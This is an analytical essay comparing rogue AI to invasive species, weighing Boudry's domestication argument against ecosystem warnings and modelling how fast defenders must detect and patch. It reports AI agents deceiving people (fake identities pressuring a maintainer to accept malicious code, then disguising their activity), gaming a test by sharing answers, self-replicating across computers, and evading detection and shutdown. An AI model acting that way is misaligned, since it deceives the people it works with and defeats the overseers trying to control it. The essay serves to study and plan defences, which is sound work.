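In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derived three indicators of AI risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. This approach can work even if AI has little else in common with a weed, as long as each quantity in the equations has a counterpart that researchers can measure. It is far from obvious what the counterpart of an enemy's attack rate or death rate would be among defenders.

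### The case that AI is not about to go feral

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks these warnings overstate how close the danger is. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, a May 2026 essay in Quillette, Boudry argues that the danger depends on who controls reproduction. Boudry compares the current situation to domestication, because companies, regulators and customers mostly want obedient, helpful systems, and developers retrain or discard the others.

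Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had already replied to this argument, which Boudry and Simon Friederich had published a year before their reply. They argue that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk and fur, which did not affect people's ability to control them, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess computers have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance would have to come from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

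Chess computers are weak evidence here because they only choose moves on a board, while agents can do much more. Scientific American describes an agent, based on the model Mythos 5, that created fake online identities and pressed a volunteer on a real software project to approve malicious code. That behaviour did not come from generations of selection in the wild. Boudry attributes apparent deception in language models to their ability to continue stories, which might explain this case too, but the code would have been just as malicious.

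The two sides also disagree about AI models that anyone can download and modify. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that with so many people copying and altering them, these models resemble an ecosystem more than a farm. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders domesticated dogs and crops, and that their varied preferences make it less likely that all AI will evolve towards one dangerous type. His argument is reasonable for the average system, but one breeder who wanted AI that spread by itself could start an invasion.

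Boudry accepts much of this and finds an accidental or malicious release plausible at some point. *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry's earlier paper with Friederich, concludes that superintelligent AI reproducing without supervision could gravely endanger human societies. Domestication is also reversible. It can leave animals and plants less able to thrive in nature, according to *Getting Back to Nature*, but many have gone feral anyway.

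In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out that AI systems have already exploited weaknesses in other computers to copy themselves without explicit prompting. They acknowledge that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but think it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. Because the worst outcome is so bad, they want regulators to act before the evidence is conclusive.

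In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that such precaution ignores the benefits people lose when a technology is restricted, but he still supports banning the release of self-replicating agents. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators first need a repeatable way to measure when an AI deployment can evolve enough to justify special controls.

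### No established population so far

No self-sustaining population of rogue AI is known. Such a population would have to obtain its own computing power and replace the copies that defenders shut down. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into other people's systems, breaking out of containment, escaping fully, and infiltrating an organisation from inside. AI agents had done the first two by October 2026, while the other two were still hypothetical.

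Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of AI agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Researchers then traced OpenAI agents to at least 12 more websites, according to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026). But posting messages on a stranger's website is much easier than surviving without a developer's computers.

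The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the 2026 incidents at Level 2 on a scale of loss of control that runs from 0 to 4. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counts three major escapes from containment but objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound human. The objection is fair if the word implies rebellion, but an AI system, like a weed, could be outside anyone's control without having a motive.

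The size of the best models is one obstacle to establishment. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts note that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably attract attention. An agent could avoid this by using a model that stays on a developer's computers, but the developer could then cut off its access. In ecological terms, some AI agents have escaped, but none is known to have established in the wild.

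### What makes defenders increase

Native enemies multiply by feeding on an invader. An insect that eats a common weed leaves more young, whether or not anyone has noticed the weed. Shutting down a rogue copy does not produce another defender, and the number of defenders depends instead on budgets, laws, what companies can sell, and how much harm people believe rogue AI is doing.

Defenders could have a great advantage over native enemies while rogue AI is rare. An insect that eats only the invader dies out if the invader is too scarce to sustain it, but a government can pay people to look for a kind of AI that does not exist yet, and to keep looking until they have found the last copy.

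The disadvantage is that rogue AI could become common without any increase in defenders. Voters and companies would have no reason to spend more on defending against a system that did little visible damage. The first people to notice an incident may prefer to keep quiet, and Axios reports concern that AI developers have not disclosed major security incidents. If incidents became rare for a few years, governments might cut funding for defenders just as rogue AI began to recover.

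Defenders also need permission to act. A beetle can eat any leaf it reaches, but a security company that finds rogue copies on a stranger's server usually has no right to switch them off. The server's owner may be abroad, hard to find, or earning money from the computing time the copies use.

As with the enemies of an introduced species, the number of defenders would not show how much effect they were having. A country could have twice as many defenders as the year before, and they could shut down twice as many copies of a rogue AI, while the number still running kept growing. Reports of more staff and more shutdowns would make this look like success.

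### Defences that already exist

Some native enemies can attack a newcomer immediately with abilities they already have, and some existing defences work against AI agents in the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute discovered the Mythos 5 incident because its general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. The volunteer the agent targeted rejected the code, as careful maintainers do with suspicious code from people.

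But defenders may fail to stop an AI system even when they can. The bird cherry ermine moth could probably eat black cherry in the Dutch dunes but almost never does. Similarly, a developer may be able to shut down its own agents but not know what they are doing. Nolan writes that the spread of OpenAI's agents across obscure websites raises questions about how the company monitors its systems.

### Planning instead of blind selection

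Australia's soapberry bugs took many generations to evolve longer beaks, and bugs with short beaks could not copy the trait from the others. But defenders could examine one captured copy of a rogue system, work out how to block it, and send the fix to millions of computers, most of which would never have encountered the system.

Computer viruses provide some evidence that defenders can adapt. Boudry notes that a new virus has an advantage until defenders recognise it, but that they usually update their protection long before it reaches every computer. This contest has lasted for decades without a true catastrophe. But most of that experience comes from programs that people wrote in advance, whereas an AI agent could change its approach during an attack.

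Defenders can also prepare before contact. In the model by Sheppard and colleagues, enemies hardly improve while the invader is rare, but researchers can study dangerous AI behaviour in a closed laboratory without waiting for rogue AI to spread. Governments can try to prevent an escape altogether. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want the reproduction of AI to remain under complete, centralised human control. This is closer to border control than to anything native enemies do. Australian border officials, for example, scrubbed Sourbut's boots to remove foreign organisms.

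Planning can still fail badly, as it did with the cane toad. People brought the toads to Australia to protect sugarcane from beetles, after confirming that the toads ate the beetles. In the fields, the beetles lived high on the canes and the toads were poor climbers, so the toads left them largely unharmed. The toads also poisoned many native predators. A defence against AI could likewise pass every laboratory test and then fail because the real system behaved differently or ran somewhere the defence couldn't reach.

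Planning doesn't guarantee a lead over blind selection either. The British research agency ARIA notes that agricultural pests evolve resistance to pesticides faster than people can replace the pesticides. Software is usually quicker to change than a pesticide, so defenders should do better against rogue AI than farmers have done against insects, although rogue AI may also change faster than insects do.

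### How rogue AI might change under pressure

Controls can favour the copies that evade them even if no copy is trying to. Suppose there are 1,000 rogue copies, and a detector always misses 10 of them because of a chance difference but finds 99% of the rest. One search leaves about 10 ordinary copies and all 10 unusual ones. If both kinds then multiply equally until there are 1,000 again, half will be unusual, and the next search will remove only about half the population, down from 98% the first time.

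A second detection method that worked in an unrelated way could prevent this. If it also found 99% of copies, including the unusual ones, the two methods together would leave an average of 0.2 copies after the first search, and usually none. This calculation assumes that no copy can evade both methods and that the searches reach every computer. Neither is likely in practice.

Rogue AI might not vary enough for this kind of selection. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) shows that language models can reproduce with inherited differences in an artificial environment that runs and trains them. Models that copied their weights, the numerical values inside them, benefited from copying accurately. They could switch off mutation, and their lineage then copied itself perfectly and stopped evolving.

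A population of identical copies would have no variation for selection to act on, and a defence that stopped one copy might stop them all. The copies would resemble the American corn of 1970, which shared a weakness to one fungus, or the genetically similar crazy ants in Texas. The model could also reproduce by teaching another model, but that took a lot of resources and lost much of its knowledge.

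However, even identical copies could learn. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) separates Darwinian evolution, or selection among existing variants, from two other ways that AI could adapt. In Lamarckian adaptation, later systems inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. In agent-directed adaptation, AI agents decide where to focus their search for improvements. An agent could pass on a discovery in a written note, without any change to its weights.

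AI agents show early signs of both learning under pressure and sharing information. When someone challenged the Mythos 5 agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It changed its behaviour within a single incident, whereas Himalayan balsam seems to have regained its defences over many generations. The agents on the German wiki were sharing test answers, but they could use the same method to warn each other about a defence.

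Speed and sharing can therefore help rogue AI as well as defenders. Defenders have more people, money and legitimate access to computers, and they can work openly. Rogue copies would have to hide, which might limit how quickly they grow and how freely they communicate. But a fix often requires many separate owners to act, and a rogue system may need only a few computers whose owners haven't done so.

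### AI systems as defenders

Defensive AI may be the closest counterpart to an enemy that adapts as fast as the invader. Boudry expects that people will need docile AI systems to hunt feral ones. Such systems could watch more computers than human staff can, respond at any hour, and learn from one another's encounters.

Digital enemies that feed on their hosts have existed in simulations for decades. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes Tierra, a virtual world in which the ecologist Tom Ray let small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Some became parasites that needed other programs to reproduce. Parasites of those parasites then appeared, along with ways of resisting them.

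Releasing a self-copying program to hunt rogue AI would repeat the risk people took with cane toads. Sourbut notes that fighting one replicator with another has usually failed. The exception is a moth that seems to keep prickly pear cactus in check in Australia without eating much of the native vegetation. There is no good reason to assume a similar remedy exists for AI.

Defensive AI does not have to reproduce by itself, though. People could decide how many copies to run and stop them afterwards. This would keep much of the speed of an evolving enemy without adding a second uncontrolled population. Someone would still have to pay for the copies and authorise them to act. Copies with broad powers to shut systems down might also harm legitimate ones, a risk similar to spillover.

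Whether defensive AI could keep up would depend partly on which system had escaped. A developer's newest model would probably be a match for an older one that had spread on stolen computers. If the newest model had escaped, the defenders might have nothing better. Defensive systems built from the same model could also share its faults, including whatever had made it hard to control.

People might not discover those faults in advance. Müller and colleagues argue that developers can test increasingly complex AI only by observing its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replies that dog breeders also chose animals by how they looked and behaved, without understanding genetics. But a breeder who misjudged one dog could usually contain the damage, whereas developers might copy a faulty defensive system across thousands of networks before anyone noticed the fault.

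### If defenders lose at the start

Ecologists can study how native enemies adapt to an invader only where they survived its arrival. An insect caught in an ecological trap like garlic mustard might die out before it could adapt, leaving nothing to measure a century later. Studying only the survivors therefore makes adaptation look more reliable than it is.

The same problem weakens one of Boudry's main reassurances. Boudry argues that rogue AI could threaten humanity's existence only if it improved so fast that it won permanently before anyone could respond. Boudry considers this implausible because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey. But the parasites and hosts that live together today are the pairs in which neither has destroyed the other, and new pairs can end differently. The parasite of the tawny crazy ant wiped out whole local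 populations of the ant within a few years.

Boudry acknowledges that early humans drove several large animals to extinction, but thinks that case was different because the animals could not match human intelligence. Rogue AI would face people with capable AI of their own. This is a good reason to expect a contest rather than a massacre, provided the defensive systems exist, work and remain under human control when the AI escapes.

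If an invader eliminates one native beetle species, hundreds of other insect species may remain that could eventually attack it. Human defenders might lack this backup because they often depend on the same electricity, communications and cloud computing companies. A rogue system that disabled or took over a few of these companies could weaken most defenders at once, leaving them no time to learn from the attack.

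An early loss can be decisive even if it isn't total. The Nevada checkerspot butterflies died out within three years after the cattle left, although the conditions that killed them soon improved. Defenders could likewise be able to recover from a long disruption but lose the institutions they needed to do so.

### If defenders catch up without winning

Native enemies seldom eradicate an invader across a whole region, so defenders who adapted in the same way would end up living with rogue AI. Boudry thinks AI copies reproducing in the wild would probably be very hard to eliminate, and expects a continuing arms race. Smallpox is the only human infectious disease people have eradicated, despite centuries of effort against many.

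Coexistence would have different causes than it does in nature, however. Specialist enemies run short of food when an invader becomes rare, whereas defenders might lose funding or interest, and the remaining copies of the AI might be the hardest to find. Eradication would be most realistic early on, while the copies were few, alike and in known places.

Living with rogue AI could also be much worse than living with a weed. When enemies reduce a plant's density by 80%, its effect on its neighbours usually falls too, but the harm from rogue AI might depend more on what the most capable copy can do than on how many copies there are. A thousand copies that send spam could be manageable, while one that could disable a hospital network would be an emergency.

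A small remaining population of rogue AI could also start a new invasion whenever defences weakened. Like the crazy ants in Texas, rogue AI could persist if it kept spreading ahead of its enemies to computers that the latest defences had not reached, even if defenders always cleared those computers eventually.

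## How long would defenders need, and how long would they have?

If past attacks on computers are a guide, defenders would need weeks or months to respond to rogue AI, and perhaps years to remove the last copies. Whether that would be soon enough depends on how fast the AI would spread, which nobody knows.

The timescales measured in ecology can't settle this question. Insects adapt over generations, often one a year, and a fungus reaches a new plant partly by chance, after crossing land or sea. These delays help explain why European plants in North America may need centuries to regain the pathogens they left behind. But a software fix or a copy of an AI system can reach another continent very quickly, without waiting for a breeding season.

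The useful comparison is between two rates: how fast the invader multiplies and how fast its enemies respond. If a population doubles every T days and the response takes D days, the population meanwhile grows by a factor of

2^(D/T)

A weed that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold if its enemies need ten years to respond. Rogue AI that doubled every week would grow just as much if defenders needed ten weeks, even though they would have responded about 50 times as fast as the weed's enemies.

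### Fixing known flaws

Rogue AI could break into computers through flaws in their software, so one measure of defenders' speed is how long organisations take to fix flaws they know about. The US government keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are already exploiting. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws in it, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop's account of a yearly report by the telecoms company Verizon. The median time to fix a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43.

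*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives more detail on the more than a billion repair records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it held steady at 9 days. Verizon's figure of 43 days is much longer, probably because it measures the time until an organisation has fixed the flaw everywhere, whereas the 9-day figure covers single cases. The longer figure matters more against an attacker that needs only a few unrepaired machines.

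Organisations closed more cases in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the number of cases had grown nearly eightfold in four years, to 527 million. Four weeks after a flaw entered the catalogue, 35% of cases were still open, compared with 27% a year earlier. About 9% had no prospect of closing soon. Qualys argues that only automated repair can close the gap, but it has an interest in this conclusion because it sells security software.

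Attackers have sped up much more than defenders. In 2018 they began exploiting a flaw 63 days after its patch came out, on average, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024 they were starting a day before the patch, and in 2025 about a week before. Quick patching can't stop an attack that starts before the patch exists. But these averages include only flaws that somebody exploited, and they could be negative because of a few attacks that began months before a patch.

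Defenders also have to notice an intruder. In the 2025 cases that Google's security business Mandiant investigated, intruders had gone unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 122 days for espionage. One hidden program stayed in some networks for nearly 400 days. Organisations commonly keep activity records for only 90 days, so they could no longer see how the intruders had got in.

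A rogue AI trying to survive would have reason to stay hidden, as a spy does. Ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to collect their money, but a hidden copy of the AI could stay silent for as long as it had a computer to run on. It would use a lot of processing power, though, and the computer's owner might notice that on a bill.

### Conficker and Emotet

Stopping an attack can take much less time than cleaning up after it. Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), began spreading in November 2008 through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. In January 2009, a third of machines still lacked the patch (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015, *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*).

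Late that month, companies and researchers formed a working group to cut the infected machines off from the worm's creators. The machines looked for instructions at 250 new web addresses a day, and the group tried to register or block them all. Two small mistakes in March let the creators update some of the machines, which then used a list of 50,000 addresses a day. Even so, the group had mostly neutralised the network within months.

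The infections lasted far longer. Their number kept rising until about the end of 2010, when the worm seems to have run out of vulnerable machines. The number then fell by 37% a year in the median country. At that rate, infections take about 18 months to halve and nearly ten years to fall by 99%. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the outbreak.

Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker infections fell faster there. Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. But a machine open to one attack is often open to others. Depending on how the researchers matched the records, 6% to 15% of the internet addresses linked to GameoverZeus, a more serious threat, also appeared in the Conficker records.

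The quick part of the Conficker response would be the hardest to repeat against rogue AI. Infected computers relied on instructions from outside, so defenders could make them fairly harmless by blocking those instructions, without having to clean each computer. A rogue AI system that runs entirely on the machine it has taken over doesn't need outside instructions, so defenders would have to find and disable every copy.

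The slow part might go better with rogue AI than it did with Conficker, which could live on an old home computer without the owner noticing. A capable AI system needs expensive processors, and the companies that own most of them have more reason than home users to check what is running on their machines.

Emotet came back even after defenders had cleaned the infected machines. It was a botnet, a network of infected computers under common control, that spread through spam and let criminals install other harmful software. Police seized its servers in January 2021, and on 25 April they removed its software from infected computers around the world. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that it returned in November. A second botnet, TrickBot, was installing Emotet on computers it already controlled.

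The new network was small at first, but Emotet became a prominent threat again, according to the security company Palo Alto Networks. Police had removed the infections without stopping everyone who could start them again. Similarly, someone who had kept a rogue AI model's weights could restart its spread even if no copy were still running.

### What AI has changed for defenders

AI has made finding flaws and writing fixes much faster. In October 2026, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, patched more than a thousand flaws. Large software companies now fix hundreds in a single update, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

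There is less evidence that organisations now install fixes faster, and each new fix adds to their work. Verizon's figures cover 2025, so they would not show an improvement in 2026. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says that reports of flaws are multiplying while repair is not speeding up, and compares this to rising prices in a stagnant economy. It links the backlog to the closure of programmes that handled such reports, including one for cURL, a data-transfer tool.

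In September 2026, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One likely reason is that mistakes do defenders more harm. An attacker loses little by crashing a stranger's server, but a hospital can't let an AI agent repair its systems unsupervised if a bad repair could shut them down.

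At the start of November, officials had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Both statements could be true if attackers were mostly using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), none of the weaknesses exploited was new. Organisations could therefore have blocked many of the attacks by taking ordinary precautions in time.

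### Doubts about replication in 2024

In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, set out a "rogue replication" threat model, which treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). AI developers were already watching for autonomous replication, but later gave it less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic originally listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases.

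The security writer Chris Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, considered autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. Rohlf argued that an escaped system would need particular processors, storage and money, and could not run on just any computer it reached. It would also be unable to examine most other systems closely enough to find ways in. No model at the time could break into well-defended systems by itself.

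Rohlf also pointed to the history of worms. Some early ones reached more than a tenth of all computers on the internet within hours, but large outbreaks became rarer after about 2010 because organisations were patching sooner and detecting attacks better, computers had become less alike, and attackers preferred to save valuable flaws for quieter uses. The rise from 32 to 43 days suggests that patching has since slowed.

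Hardware is still an obstacle, but paying for it may be easier than it seems. Rohlf thought that an AI agent could probably earn enough from legitimate online work to keep running, though not enough to train new models. Crime could bring in much more, and Rohlf put the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million. Assuming a processor rents for $2 an hour, 10,000 would cost about $14.4 million a month, roughly three such payments. It might be harder to keep renting that many without a supplier or the police asking who the customer was.

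### What AI systems can do now

Rohlf's argument about ability quickly became outdated. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do many of the separate tasks that replication requires, with a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks in the RepliBench test when allowed ten tries at each task. But *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) found significant, persistent obstacles to replication, including models losing track of earlier information.

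By May 2026, some models could both break into a computer and set up a working AI system on it in simple conditions. In tests by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. These rates exclude attempts in which the model refused.

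The Claude and GPT models were installing copies of another model, Qwen, because they had no access to their own weights. Qwen models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and some of them copied themselves. A small one that runs on a single processor did so in 33% of attempts.

In one trial, this small model spread from a computer in Canada to three others, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. If every copy could make another at that pace, ten doublings would take about nine hours. But the researchers had given the computers suitable processors and deliberately weak security, and nobody was defending them. Copying itself can be quick, so the spread of rogue AI would depend mainly on how quickly it could find usable computers.

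AI systems have also become much better at breaking into well-defended networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. *Zero Energy*, the institute's hardest network so far, has much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

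*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to complete the test, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The institute that ran the test had spent five months building the network. It tested the models with their safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. The test did not require the models to copy themselves or find processors to run on.

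The institute says its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI applies this rating if, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Even so, in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any "elite" challenges. Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges on real software and hardware, and Sol solved 17%.

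AI agents have often needed much less skill than this. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Patching software does not stop an agent that has a valid password.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated 8 months. This is growth in ability, not in the number of rogue copies, but it limits how long a defence designed for today's models will be adequate.

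Defenders may have some time to prepare before comparable open-weight models appear. Once people have downloaded such models, nobody can recall them. In tests during 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber ability, and later tests found smaller gaps. If the 2025 gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, open-weight models would match it between about May and September 2027. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will keep up with the most recent jumps in ability.

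### Ten doublings: an illustration

Suppose, purely for illustration, that rogue AI starts with 10 processors and defenders want to stop it before it has 10,000. That many processors could run 10,000 copies of the small model that spread across three continents, though a larger model would need several processors per copy. Growing from 10 to 10,000 takes about ten doublings, or about ten weeks if the number doubles every week and ten months if it doubles every month.

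The table shows how many processors the AI would have by the time defenders had noticed it and closed the flaw it was using. The times to notice are Mandiant's medians for all intrusions and for espionage. The times to fix are the medians from Qualys and Verizon.

| Days to notice | Days to fix | Processors if doubling weekly | Processors if doubling monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9 | 98 | 17 |
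| 14 | 43 | 2,800 | 37 |
| 122 | 43 | More than 10,000 | 430 |

If the AI doubles monthly, even the slowest of these responses comes in time. If it doubles weekly, it passes 10,000 processors on about day 70, long before defenders would notice it if they took as long as they do to notice espionage. If the fix takes 43 days, defenders must notice the AI within 27 days when it doubles weekly, or within about 260 days when it doubles monthly.

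Detecting the AI earlier also leaves defenders fewer processors to clear. If the number doubles every week, detection after 7 days instead of 14 would reduce the 2,800 in the second row to 1,400.

Closing a flaw does not remove the copies already running. To shrink a population that doubles every week, defenders have to remove more than half of it each week. Conficker infections fell by about 4% a month. If defenders removed rogue AI at that rate while it doubled monthly, they would delay its growth to 10,000 processors by only about 18 days.

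If defenders have a fixed capacity, a delay of a few days could decide whether they win. Suppose that the AI's processors double in number every week and defenders can clear 200 at the end of each week. If they start when the AI has 160 processors, it has 120 left after one week, 40 after two and none after three. If they start a week later, when it has 320, it has 440 after one week and 680 after two, and they never catch up. With monthly doubling, the same team could wait almost seven months before the AI outgrew its capacity, instead of about 30 days.

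An incomplete takedown would start the process again. If 10 processors survived and the number doubled monthly, the AI would be back at 10,000 in ten months, about as long as Emotet was inactive after police seized its servers. If the number doubled weekly, regrowth would take ten weeks.

Real growth would probably be less steady. It would slow as easy targets ran out, as Conficker's did, and suitable processors are harder to find in large numbers than old Windows computers. But these processors are concentrated in data centres, so a single break-in could provide thousands at once, leaving defenders without the weeks of gradual growth in which they might have noticed the spread.
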